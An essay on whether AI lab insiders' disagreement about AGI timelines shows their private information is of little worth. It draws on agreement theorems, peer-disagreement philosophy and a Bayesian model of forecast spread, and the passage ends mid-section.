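# Disagreement among AI Lab Insiders as Evidence about the Value of Private Information

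## The question and its basic terms

Frontier AI companies, or labs, develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Their staff can see models, experiments and plans that outsiders cannot, yet they disagree by years about when AI will match or surpass humans. Two lab leaders, each with access to his own company's unreleased models, disagreed publicly in January 2026 at a meeting in Davos, Switzerland. According to the World Economic Forum transcript of their session, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, "maybe a little longer", while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke of five to ten years for his own, broader target.

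People are often quick to infer from cases like this that the secrets inside the labs can't be decisive, because if they were, the people who know them would agree. Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings* makes a closely related argument, counting a disagreement between the heads of the same two companies as evidence of "genuine uncertainty at the frontier". Results called agreement theorems give the intuition some mathematical support by setting out conditions under which honest reasoners cannot knowingly go on disagreeing.

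One reply is that insiders may agree more than outsiders do, even if they don't agree completely. Amodei and Hassabis, whose forecasts range from one to ten years, are close together compared with the German academic Kristian Kersting, who told Fortune (2025) that computers will need "a long time, if ever" to match human intelligence. Another reply is that insiders may know different secrets. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that OpenAI had an early version of its reasoning model o1 by November 2023 and released the model in September 2024. During those ten months, an OpenAI researcher and a DeepMind researcher could have disagreed about the future simply because only one of them had seen o1.

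This matters outside the labs because many people defer to insiders, whom they expect to know more. Governments would plan differently for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at most cognitive work) in two years than in twenty. When Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast AGI by 2027, a critic replied in Lawfare that a later date by itself "changes the policy prescription," because with more time, desperate measures to win a race become unnecessary. Deferring to an insider's forecast makes sense if private information makes it better than other people's, but there is less reason to defer if the forecast comes mostly from temperament and background assumptions.

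### What an insider sees

In this report, an insider is someone who works at a frontier AI company and sees its unreleased models, experiments or plans. Private information means facts that are available inside a company but not yet public. A former insider is someone who has left such a company. Yann LeCun, a prominent example, quit Meta in November 2025. Two months later at Davos, he argued that large language models, the technology behind all the leading systems, will never reach humanlike intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

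Some of this information bears on how fast AI is moving. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the long first stage of building a model) about seven months before the public could use it, and Buck writes that he would have liked to know during that time how much more intelligent it was than one might have expected. Insiders also learn which training methods work, and some learn which have disappointed. Other private information could considerably change a person's view of AI's dangers without changing when they expect AGI. For example, Buck thinks the most important thing employees know and he doesn't is how companies train their models to behave safely, along with how the organisation reacts when something goes wrong.

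Insiders also lack some information. An employee of one company learns about a rival's work through rumour and product launches, much as outsiders do, and companies restrict access to some projects even among their own staff. So we can't assume that two insiders are equally informed, meaning that they have access to evidence of about the same relevance and quality. The Davos inference works only if they are close to equally informed.

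### What a timeline is

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The most useful timelines give probabilities for many dates. For example, a forecaster might put a 10% chance on AGI by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2032 and 90% by the end of 2050. Her median date is 2032, meaning she thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by the end of that year. She could also truthfully say "as early as 2027" or "some time between 2027 and 2050", or name the single year she finds most likely, which may well be earlier than her median because the later probability is spread over many years. Newspapers could report her forecast as "AGI in 2027" or "AGI by mid-century", so two forecasters quoted in those terms might hold identical views despite seeming to be a generation apart.

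Public forecasts often mix these forms. Amodei used several in January 2026 alone. On stage, he gave a loose guess of one to two years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI, Amodei (2026) wrote that the technology could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be considerably further out. This is an "as early as" date, which commits him to very little about his median. A passage from the same essay that appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives a conditional forecast. If the exponential trend continues, which he calls uncertain, AI will surpass humans at essentially everything within a few years. Turning that forecast into a timeline requires knowing how likely he thinks the trend is to continue.

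Hassabis's remarks also need some care, because his two figures don't quite match. He stood by an earlier forecast of a 50% chance by the end of the decade, which would put his median around 2030, but he also gave a range of five to ten years, which from January 2026 means 2031 to 2036. The mismatch is small and he was speaking off the cuff, but the choice of figure changes how he compares with Amodei. Carefully published forecasts can be misreported too. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects articles in the Guardian and other papers that, in the group's view, contained substantial errors about its past and current forecasts.

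The stated level of capability also differs from speaker to speaker. In his essay, Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", which he describes as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, but without a body. Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and Kahn quotes him insisting that "all" extends to the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. At Davos he added working robotics to the list. His definition is more demanding, so some part of the gap between the two men's dates reflects their different definitions rather than a disagreement. Nobody can tell from their public remarks how large that part is.

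"Spread" here means the distance between different people's central forecasts, as distinct from the uncertainty each person feels. Two forecasters may both have a median of 2032, with no spread between them, yet each may be very uncertain and accept that AGI could come in 2027 or 2060. Two others may have a spread of 12 years but little individual uncertainty, if one is quite sure of 2028 and the other of 2040. Private information could reduce either spread or uncertainty without changing the other.

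### Priors, interpretations and who joins a lab

If two people have the same access and use the same definition but still give different medians, the difference comes from their priors or their interpretations of the evidence. A prior is what a person believed before seeing a given piece of evidence. Someone who starts from the observation that the world usually changes slowly will want much more proof before expecting AGI in three years than someone who has watched AI improve steadily for a decade and expects that to continue. An interpretation is a person's judgment of how strongly, and in which direction, the evidence bears on the question.

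Insiders can interpret the same private information differently. Suppose two colleagues at an AI company see that an unreleased model can do nearly all of the company's programming. One concludes that AI will soon be doing AI research, with each model helping to build the next, and makes his predicted date years earlier. The other hardly changes hers, because a computer can quickly check whether a program works, while a new theory in physics may need slow experiments. Amodei and Hassabis differ along roughly these lines. Since both colleagues have seen the same model, looking at it again would do little to settle their disagreement.

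In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini writes that he feels most people decide what they want to believe and then look for support, and he urges everyone to keep wide margins of error. He doesn't claim to have measured this. If he's right, more private information would often give people better arguments for the date they had already predicted.

Priors also affect who becomes an insider. People who already expect fast progress have more reason to join a frontier lab, a tendency called selection. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on the future of AI, suggested to Fortune that the gap between academics and industry leaders may simply reflect the attitudes people had when they chose a career. Selection can also affect who leaves. LeCun told his Davos audience that his doubts about language models had made him unpopular at Meta, and that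 the company's exclusive bet on them contributed to his leaving. When sceptics stay away or leave, the remaining insiders will agree with one another more. This weakens the reply that insiders agree more than outsiders do, because the extra agreement may have nothing to do with private information.

### Valuable information and decisive information

Information is valuable to a forecaster if it reduces error, and decisive in a dispute if it brings the people who disagree into agreement. It can have either property without the other, though the two are easy to confuse.

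Suppose two insiders have median dates for AGI of 2030 and 2038. Both see an unreleased model that is better than they expected, and each moves the date two years earlier, to 2028 and 2036. If AGI then arrives in 2027, both forecasts have improved, so the information was valuable to both insiders even though they still disagree by eight years. Information can also end a disagreement while making both forecasts worse. Suppose the same two insiders instead see a model that scores extremely well on a test, and don't know that the answers were accidentally included in its training data. Both move their dates to 2028, and AGI arrives in 2045.

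The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, makes the same distinction in its methods. Its project on the dangers of AI brought together people who were worried and people who weren't, and used separate measures called "Value of Information" and "Value of Discrimination". The Institute's researchers noted that further research into one side's main uncertainties would often fail to persuade the other side. The dispute was about catastrophe rather than timelines, but there is no obvious reason why timelines should be different.

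The inference from Davos is therefore more limited than it seems. Disagreement among insiders can count against the claim that their secrets are decisive, but not against the claim that the secrets are valuable, since two people can both be better informed than the public and still make forecasts that are years apart.

Private information is clearly valuable on some questions. In *When Will We Reach AGI*, Drew describes companies scrambling to keep employees from using confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as the release of a new model. An employee who knows the release date has an advantage over bettors who don't. But the company itself decides when to release a model, whereas the date of AGI depends on research that nobody has done yet, at several companies. It's much less clear that anyone holds a comparable secret about that date.

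### Three positions

One possible view is that private information largely settles the question. On this view, insiders still disagree because they have unequal access to information and use different definitions, and their forecasts would converge if the labs pooled what they know. Few people defend this view explicitly, but anyone who treats an insider's date as nearly conclusive assumes it. Supporters of more openness need only the weaker claim that the labs have something useful to show. Amodei, for example, lists transparency laws in a later essay among the measures that would give the world "better insight into what is coming".

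A more moderate view is that private information helps but does not resolve most of the disagreement. Buck holds a similar view. He believes the labs have rather little privileged information that matters for safety, and that as a well-connected outsider he can still make reasonable decisions. His judgement only partly applies to timelines, because he is asking what would help him make AI go well, which is a broader question than when AGI will come. He also expects the situation to change. If one company gets far ahead because its own models speed up its research, it will be under less pressure to release them, and its staff could come to know far more than everyone else.

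The most sceptical view is that private information adds little to what is already public. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, a December 2024 essay, that industry leaders are "not significantly better informed than the rest of us" and that vested interests heavily influence their forecasts. As evidence, they noted that industry figures had long predicted that ever larger models would keep delivering progress, but several dropped the idea within weeks, after press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into trouble with their next models. Narayanan and colleagues saw very little new information behind the shift. However, the models were unreleased, so people at those companies presumably knew of the trouble before the reporters did. The episode could therefore be a case of valuable private information that was held for a while and then leaked.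 It does give a reason not to trust the leaders' public statements, but those statements may not reflect what they know.

These views lead to different expectations. If secrets settle the question, people who disagree should move close together once they have seen the same ones, and insiders' forecasts should be clearly more accurate than outsiders'. If secrets help without settling much, insiders should be somewhat more accurate, and most of their disagreement should remain after they share what they know. If secrets add little, a well-read outsider should do about as well as a lab employee. The answer may also depend on how far ahead people are forecasting, since someone who knows exactly what next spring's model can do may have no special knowledge of 2035.

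## When people with the same evidence should agree

The inference from Davos relies on the idea that reasonable people who know each other's views can't go on disagreeing. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved a version of this idea in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He considered two people who start from the same prior and may then see quite different evidence. Each arrives at a new probability for some event, called a posterior. Aumann showed that if the two posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal.

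Common knowledge is a demanding condition. Both people must know something, each must know that the other knows it, each must know that the other knows that, and so on without end. If two people watch something happen and see each other watching, the event becomes common knowledge. Aumann thinks two people's posteriors also become common knowledge when they tell each other what those posteriors are and trust each other. They don't have to reveal their evidence, so in principle the theorem covers the heads of rival labs who have never seen each other's models.

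### A worked example

Suppose that Ana and Ben work at different labs. The world might be in any of four states, which both consider equally likely at first, and AGI arrives by 2030 in states 1 and 4. Ana's experiments tell her whether the real state is one of the first two or one of the last two. Ben's experiments tell him only whether or not it is state 4. Each person's way of grouping the states is a partition, which means that they know which group they are in but can't tell apart the states inside it. (Aumann gives this example with letters and no labs.)

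| Real state | AGI by 2030? | States Ana considers possible | Ana's probability | States Ben considers possible | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | No | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | No | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Yes | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |

The real state is 1, so Ana gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 1/2 and Ben gives it 1/3. They disagree even though each can work out the other's number. Ana knows Ben's number because it is 1/3 in both states she considers possible, and Ben knows Ana's because it is 1/2 in every state. However, Ben thinks the state could be 3, and in state 3 Ana wouldn't know whether he was at 1/3 or certain. His number is therefore not common knowledge, and the theorem doesn't rule out their disagreement.

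Now suppose they take turns stating their probabilities. Ana says "1/2". Ben learns nothing from this, since she would say it in any state. Ben says "1/3", which rules out state 4. Ana had already ruled that out, so she says "1/2" again. If the state had been 3, Ben's answer would have left Ana with only state 3, and she would have said "0". Ben can therefore rule out state 3, which leaves him with states 1 and 2, and he moves to 1/2.

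The proof of the theorem uses the smallest set of states, P, that contains the real one and is made up of whole groups from Ana's partition and also of whole groups from Ben's. If Ana's posterior is common knowledge, it equals q₁ in all her groups inside P. Averaging over those groups gives the probability of the event given P, so that probability is also q₁. If Ben's posterior, q₂, is common knowledge too, the same reasoning shows that the probability is q₂. Ana and Ben share a prior, so they assign the event the same probability given P, and q₁ = q₂. In the example, P contains all four states. Ben's probability is 1/3 in three of them and 1 in the fourth, which averages to 1/2, the same as Ana's.

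### What a conversation can reveal

Ana and Ben's conversation illustrates a general result. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied people with a common prior who take turns announcing their probabilities, each updating on what the other has just said. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) restates the conclusion that such conversations always end, with the two people in agreement, and extends the work. Before they agree, both people may repeat the same probabilities for many rounds, with no apparent progress.

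People can also agree without having used everything they know. Suppose Ana and Ben each secretly toss a fair coin and want to know the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2, and neither has a reason to change that estimate, although they would know the answer if they showed each other their coins. The 1982 paper describes such cases as rare. Hearing someone's exact probability usually reveals their evidence, because different bodies of evidence usually lead to at least slightly different numbers. But many different bodies of evidence could lead someone to say "five to ten years", so lab leaders who trade remarks like this may learn very little about each other's experiments.

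Aumann gives an example of the same difficulty. Two people have a coin of unknown bias and consider every bias equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. If they know they had one toss each, each can infer the other's result from the other's estimate, and both move to 1/2. Suppose instead that they had four tosses each, and one got three heads while the other got three tails. Their estimates are again 2/3 and 1/3, but neither knows how many tosses the other made. Each might reasonably give more weight to their own tosses, and they would need further exchanges to agree. The heads of rival labs are in a similar position, because neither knows how many experiments lie behind the other's date.

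### Do lab leaders meet the conditions?

Two people who state their forecast dates on the same stage come fairly close to having common knowledge of them. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews later work that relaxes many of Aumann's assumptions and concludes that a small chance of misunderstanding justifies only a small difference of opinion. At Davos, though, the chance of misunderstanding was not small, because Amodei and Hassabis had different targets in mind, and Aumann's theorem applies only to probabilities for the same event.

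Sincerity is harder to assume, because lab leaders speak to investors, possible recruits and governments as well as to each other. Critics such as Narayanan and colleagues think that vested interests shape the leaders' forecasts. Even two honest leaders could fail to converge if each suspected the other of exaggerating. If Hassabis thought another leader's date was partly a sales pitch, for example, he would have no reason to move his own forecast towards it.

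The theorem also assumes that people update rationally. Geanakoplos (2021) says that economic models treat everyone as a Sherlock Holmes, whereas most people are probably much more like Dr Watson. Cowen and Hanson argue that agreement requires less than perfect rationality. They imagine a company full of irrational employees whose truth-seeking chief executive treats what they say as data and corrects for their biases. The company's official statements could still be rational, and it wouldn't knowingly disagree with another company run in the same way. A person with many biases could also reach agreement if some part of their mind played the same role as the chief executive.

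Under this assumption, once Ana has heard Ben's estimate and given her own, her best guess of his next estimate should be the number she just gave. If she expected his to be lower, she would have a reason to lower hers first. Yet in ordinary arguments, as Cowen and Hanson point out, people can easily predict the direction in which the other person will disagree with them. Anyone who had followed Amodei and Hassabis could have guessed which of them would give the later date at Davos. At least one of the conditions must therefore fail, though the mismatch between the two men's definitions might be enough to explain their predictable disagreement.

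### Must rational people share a prior?

Cowen and Hanson find that Aumann's result holds under changes to most of its assumptions, but not to the common prior. Suppose Ana starts with a 10% probability of AGI by 2030 and Ben starts with 50%. Both then see evidence that they agree is three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, Ana moves to 25% and Ben to 75%. The gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 50, even though they saw the same evidence, interpreted it the same way and made no mistakes.

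Whether this could happen to two rational people depends on whether they can have different priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they can't, because people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann's theorem relies on this view, but Aumann admitted that the theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities. He didn't think this was conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors, like the biases psychologists had begun to document.

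Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people want different things but insist that they start with the same expectations, known as a common prior. The standard theory of choice derives both a utility function, which describes what a person wants, and a set of probabilities, which describes what they expect, separately for each person. Morris also presents what may be the most compelling argument against the assumption: if everyone had a common prior, public disagreement among rational people would be impossible, yet it seems to be everywhere.

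One reply is that an expectation, unlike a taste, can be wrong. If Ana learned that she was cautious about AI only because she joined her lab during a dull year, and that Ben was bold only because he joined during an exciting one, it would be odd for either to trust their own prior over the other's. Hanson (2006) proved that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. But this condition is hard to meet, because Ben could say that the exciting year taught him something real about AI, and then he and Ana would also disagree about where their priors came from.

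The case for different priors seems strong for AGI forecasts, because forecasters have no agreed set of past events to count and more than one reasonable place to start. But *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects the claim that "anything can happen" without a common prior. In the standard models, people with different priors know exactly how their priors differ, so each can work out what the other would conclude from any evidence. If Amodei could predict what Hassabis would think after a year at Anthropic, and the prediction still differed from Amodei's own view, their priors would probably explain the difference. If he couldn't predict Hassabis's view, they might have more to learn from each other.

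### Overrating one's own reasoning

Cowen and Hanson's less flattering explanation of persistent disagreement is that each person starts out believing they reason better than others. People's beliefs are affected by accidents, such as their mood and how they first heard about a subject. Someone who took this seriously would give another person's view as much weight as their own, unless they had evidence of being more reliable. But someone who trusts their own reasoning more will keep the beliefs those accidents produced, and two such people can disagree indefinitely on almost any subject.

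The evidence for this comes partly from surveys. In one, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, nearly half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field. Cowen and Hanson add that people readily criticise self-serving beliefs in others, so people who hold such beliefs are breaking a standard they themselves uphold. The two economists call typical disagreements dishonest in this sense. They don't mean that people lie, since most people believe most of what they say.

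Cowen and Hanson's argument applies well to the heads of AI companies. Self-confidence helps people persuade investors and keep going when a project is failing, so those who reach the top of a lab may trust their own judgement unusually strongly. The argument also applies to sceptics outside the labs, since a professor who dismisses every insider may be trusting his own judgement too much. If Cowen and Hanson are right, two insiders may disagree because of how much each trusts himself, and their disagreement would give outsiders little evidence of how useful the labs' secrets are.

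Still, Cowen and Hanson's argument is weaker for AGI than for many everyday disagreements. It works best when two people are clearly discussing the same question and have no good reason to start with different beliefs. They also base it on what they call "stylized facts" about how people argue, and they accept that some of these may be wrong. The surveys show that people overrate themselves, but not that this is the main reason they disagree.

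### Will more evidence bring them together?

Aumann's theorem is about people who share a prior but have different evidence. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about people who have different priors but see the same evidence, which is closer to the situation of two colleagues inside one lab. According to QuantEcon's lecture on the theorem, *Merging of Opinions*, the main condition is that neither person rules out anything the other considers possible. If they then watch the same stream of data forever, their probabilities for everything still to come in the stream will almost certainly merge. In *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, Parmigiani (2012) says more simply that the two people must be rational and "not too opinionated".

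QuantEcon simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The sceptic starts by expecting heads on about 11% of tosses and the optimist on about 89%. After 600 tosses, 64.3% of which came up heads, they put the chance of heads on the next toss at about 64% and 65%. (Strictly speaking, a related theorem guarantees this convergence for a coin with a fixed bias.) If there had been only ten tosses, six of them heads, the sceptic would have expected heads on 37% of tosses and the optimist on 74%.

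Forecasting AGI is more like watching ten tosses than 600, because there have been only a handful of generations of frontier models and AGI will arrive at most once. An insider who sees a new model six months early gets a few extra tosses, which are useful but may not bring two very different priors much closer. Blackwell and Dubins don't say how long merging will take, and two colleagues could easily still disagree on the day AGI arrives.

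Even unlimited shared evidence may not lead people to agree if they aren't sure how to interpret it. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, distinguish predicting further data from knowing what the data mean. Two colleagues might come to predict next year's test scores equally well and still disagree about whether high scores show that AGI is near.

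Their main example, with invented figures, works roughly like this. Either AGI is near or it isn't, and a long series of tests gives positive or negative results. Ana is almost sure that the tests are right very close to 70% of the time, and Ben is almost sure it's very close to 72%. Both leave a tiny chance that the results are meaningless. Suppose that 70% of the results are positive. Ana concludes that AGI is near. But Ben expected 72% positive results if AGI was near and 28% if it wasn't, and after enough tests a two-point discrepancy is too large to be luck. He decides that the tests are meaningless and returns to his prior.

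If Ana started at 1/3 and Ben at 2/3, they will end up at least about 1/3 apart, however many results they see. Making them more confident in the tests doesn't remove the gap. As the chance that the results are meaningless approaches zero, each becomes practically certain that they will learn the truth and the other won't.

People do lose faith in evidence that is too good, so the example is less contrived than it may seem. Acemoglu and colleagues ask what inspectors would conclude from finding nuclear residue in a country. Residue at three sites would look like proof of a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere would make the inspectors suspect their instruments. Similarly, when a model gets nearly every question right on a test meant to be hard, one insider may see a huge advance while another suspects that the test was too easy or that the answers had leaked.

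Whether people with the same evidence end up agreeing depends on how quickly the probability they assign to a reliability figure falls as that figure moves away from the one they expect. If it falls very fast, as in a bell curve, agreement is robust. If it falls slowly, a small doubt about the evidence can keep people far apart for good. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that people who will disagree in the end can first come very close together for long periods, so even if two insiders' forecasts were converging, further evidence could drive them apart again. Private information would do most to bring insiders together if it were about how to interpret the tests, rather than just more results.

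### Can the same evidence support two answers?

Philosophers have a similar debate about evidence in general. In *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), Roger White defended the view now known as uniqueness, which holds that a body of evidence supports only one reasonable attitude towards any claim. Applied to probabilities, this is close to saying there is only one rational prior. Permissivists think people can sometimes reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

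In his best-known argument, White supposes that the evidence permits you to believe either that a defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. You could then skip weighing the evidence and take a pill that gives you one of the two beliefs at random, since either would be reasonable. This seems absurd, because a belief picked at random has no connection with the truth, and White concludes that the evidence can't have permitted both.

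Permissivists reply that everyone judges evidence by some set of standards. Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2014 that these standards differ between people, and that each person can reasonably expect their own to lead to the truth. Someone who forms a belief by following her standards therefore has a reason to trust it that she wouldn't have if she got it from the pill. But someone whose standards lead to the opposite belief can say the same. A mild permissivism is easier to accept. It's hard to believe that everything known about AI makes 31% a reasonable probability for AGI by 2030 and 32% an unreasonable one, but it's also hard to believe that 5% and 95% fit the same facts equally well.

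If uniqueness is true, an outsider who sees two insiders disagree can infer that they have different evidence or that at least one has misjudged it. That is a reason to trust each of them a little less and to ask what each has seen that the other hasn't. If permissivism is true, both may have reasoned without error, so the outsider can't treat their disagreement as a sign of a mistake. She also can't simply adopt one insider's predicted date, because it depends on standards she may not share. She would do better to ask what the insiders saw and judge it by her own standards.

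### Should people who disagree move closer?

A separate dispute concerns what two people should do once they discover they disagree. It usually involves epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed about a question and equally good at thinking about it. David Christensen's standard example, from 2007, is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic each work out each person's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident and consider the other's answer about as likely to be right as their own.

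Adam Elga defended a similar position, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He says you should ask what chance you would have given yourself, before working through the problem, of being right if you and the other person disagreed. For a true peer, the answer is one half. Otherwise, Elga argues, you could disagree with someone a hundred times, favour yourself each time, and conclude that you were the better judge without ever checking who was right.

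Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% probability of AGI by 2030. Ana correctly says 20%, and Ben, misreading the evidence, says 80%. Under the equal weight view both should move to about 50%, even though the original evidence hasn't changed. In 2005 Kelly argued that someone in Ana's position may stand firm. By 2010 he accepted that a peer's opinion is evidence too, but thought it should be weighed together with the original evidence. On this later view Ana should move somewhat, and Ben should move further. The usual reply is that Ben feels just as sure as Ana that he reasoned well, so telling people to stand firm if they are right doesn't help them find out whether they are.

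Elga also limits the scope of his view. In a dispute about abortion, he says, the two sides disagree about so many related questions that neither has any reason to regard the other as a peer on abortion itself. The same may be true of AGI. Insiders who disagree about when it will arrive often disagree about whether language models really understand anything, or whether AI can do science without slow experiments. Each can therefore think the other has poor judgement on the subject and keep their own estimate without breaking Elga's rule.

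An outsider doesn't have this excuse unless she has her own view on those related questions. If she considers the two insiders equally reliable, conciliatory views like Elga's and Christensen's suggest giving their forecasts equal weight, which might mean a probability of about 50% if one says 20% and the other says 80%. She can do this even if neither insider changes their forecast. If Kelly is right, she could do better by working out who had read the evidence correctly and following that person. But most of the relevant evidence may be private to a lab, so she would have to rely on indirect signs such as each insider's past forecasts. She would also have more reason to want the evidence itself than more insiders' dates.

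## What the spread of forecasts can reveal about private information

An outsider who can't see the evidence inside the labs can still see the insiders' forecasts and measure how far apart they are. A simple model shows how much she could learn from that distance. Suppose Ana and Ben now work at the same lab. Before they joined, Ana expected AGI in 30 years and Ben expected it in 3. They have since seen the same private evidence, and each has combined it with what they already believed. (All the figures for Ana and Ben are invented for illustration.)

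The model puts waiting times on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so 3 years is as far from 30 as 30 is from 300. This suits timelines because a two-year difference is large between forecasts of 1 and 3 years but hardly matters between forecasts of 40 and 42. Ana's and Ben's initial forecasts differ by a factor of 10, so in base 10 they start one unit apart.

Each person's new forecast is a weighted average:

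forecast = (1 − w)m + ws

Here m is the wait the person expected beforehand, s is the wait that the evidence would suggest on its own, and w is the weight of the evidence, between 0 and 1. Both waits are logarithms. If the uncertainty about each follows a bell curve on this scale, Bayes' rule gives

w = q/(p + q)

where p is the precision of the prior and q is the precision of the evidence. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a narrow bell curve has a high precision. Suppose Ana thinks there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the real wait is within a factor of 3.2 of her estimate, or between about 9 and 95 years. Her standard deviation is then 0.5 and her variance 0.25, which makes her precision 4. Evidence with a precision of 12 would get a weight of 12/16, or 0.75.

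If Ben is as sure of his prior as Ana is of hers, both give the evidence the same weight. When we subtract his forecast from hers, the ws terms cancel:

[(1 − w)m₁ + ws] − [(1 − w)m₂ + ws] = (1 − w)(m₁ − m₂)

Shared evidence therefore shrinks the gap to (1 − w) times its original size. With w = 0.75, a quarter of the gap remains. Because the scale is logarithmic, the ratio between the forecasts falls from 10 to 10^0.25, or about 1.8. If the evidence suggests a wait of 10 years, Ana moves from 30 years to about 13 and Ben from 3 to about 7. If it had suggested 50 years, both forecasts would be later but would still differ by a factor of about 1.8.

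An outsider can try to run this calculation backwards. Suppose she knows where Ana and Ben started and sees them end a factor of 5 apart. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is about 0.70, so 70% of the original gap remains and w is about 0.30. She would conclude that the lab's private evidence is less than half as precise as the beliefs its staff arrived with. People who infer from the disagreement at Davos that the labs' secrets can't be worth much reason roughly this way.

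### One gap, several explanations

The backwards calculation assumes that Ana and Ben agree about what the evidence means. Suppose instead that each has a personal reading of it, b, which makes the wait it suggests longer or shorter. Ana thinks the evidence suggests s + b₁ and Ben thinks it suggests s + b₂. The gap between their forecasts becomes

(1 − w)(m₁ − m₂) + w(b₁ − b₂)

As the evidence becomes more precise, w approaches 1, so their priors stop mattering and the gap between their forecasts approaches the full gap between their readings of the evidence. If Ana thinks a very large set of test results suggests 25 years and Ben thinks the same results suggest 5, their forecasts will stay a factor of 5 apart however many more results they see.

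| Weight of the evidence (w) | How far apart their readings of it are | How far apart their forecasts end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | They read it the same way | A factor of 5 |
| 0.75 | A factor of 4 | A factor of 5 |
| Almost 1 | A factor of 5 | A factor of 5 |

The outsider sees only the final column, so she can't tell whether the evidence is weak or overwhelming. Economists call this an identification problem, because more than one set of causes would produce the same data. In practice she also doesn't know where the insiders started, since nobody has a record of what Amodei and Hassabis would have forecast without inside information. If Ana and Ben had started a factor of 25 apart, they could end a factor of 5 apart with identical readings and a weight of 0.5.

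People may also weigh the same evidence differently. *Evolution of forecast disagreement in a Bayesian learning model* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2008) allows for this among economic forecasters, along with differences in priors and interpretation. Suppose Ana and Ben had both started at 30 years and agreed that the evidence suggested 3. If Ana gave the evidence a weight of 0.30 and Ben gave it 0.75, she would end at about 15 years and he would end at about 5.

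Agreement can also mislead the outsider. Suppose Ana initially forecasts 30 years but thinks the evidence suggests 3, while Ben initially forecasts 3 and thinks the evidence suggests 30. If both give the evidence a weight of 0.5, they will both forecast about nine and a half years. They would seem to have settled their disagreement, but more evidence of the same kind would make their forecasts diverge again.

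Some evidence from financial markets suggests that personal readings of public news matter. Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, compared trading volumes with share returns around public announcements. They argued that the usual assumption that everyone interprets public news identically didn't fit the pattern, and built a model with differing interpretations that did. Readings can also change. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) shows that when people disagree about how biased a source is, further information from it can push their opinions further from each other and from the truth. Insiders who disagree about whether a benchmark overstates AI models' abilities are in a similar position, and Acemoglu and colleagues' example of the two testers showed how long such a disagreement can last.

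The outsider could learn more by asking Ana and Ben what date the private evidence would suggest to them if they had no other beliefs about AGI. If they gave the same answer, the gap between their forecasts could not come from reading that evidence differently. The question is hard to answer, though, because few people can separate what they have seen from what they expected to see.

### Better forecasts that still disagree

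The model can quantify the earlier point that evidence may be valuable without being decisive. Suppose the weight is 0.30, the evidence suggests 10 years, and AGI arrives after 10 years. The evidence moves Ana's forecast from 30 years to about 22, reducing her error from a factor of 3 to about 2.2. It moves Ben's forecast from 3 years to a little over 4, reducing his error from a factor of 3.3 to about 2.3. Their forecasts still differ by a factor of 5.

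A narrow spread doesn't show that forecasters know much. *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) models financial analysts who each combine public information with a private signal. Each analyst's error has a part that all the analysts share, which comes from the public information, and a part that comes from the private signal. The spread reflects only the private part. If everyone at a lab extrapolates from the same misleading graph, they could all forecast AGI in four years and be wrong by decades.

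Barron and colleagues combine the spread of forecasts with the error of the average forecast to find out how good the shared information is. This works for company earnings because the company soon announces the real figure, but nobody can do the same for AGI until it arrives.

Forecasters can even converge because they know less. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes a "stale-consensus effect", in which forecasts drift towards the same long-run average as everyone's information gets older. The spread shrinks while each person's uncertainty grows. AGI has no long-run average, but something similar could happen among outsiders. If people with no recent information all fall back on the same famous survey, they will seem to agree more than insiders who are following the latest experiments.

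### Is the spread smaller among insiders than among outsiders?

We can learn little about private information from the spread of one group's forecasts, but we can learn more by comparing insiders with outsiders. If insiders share evidence that outsiders lack and interpret it similarly, their forecasts should be closer together than outsiders' forecasts.

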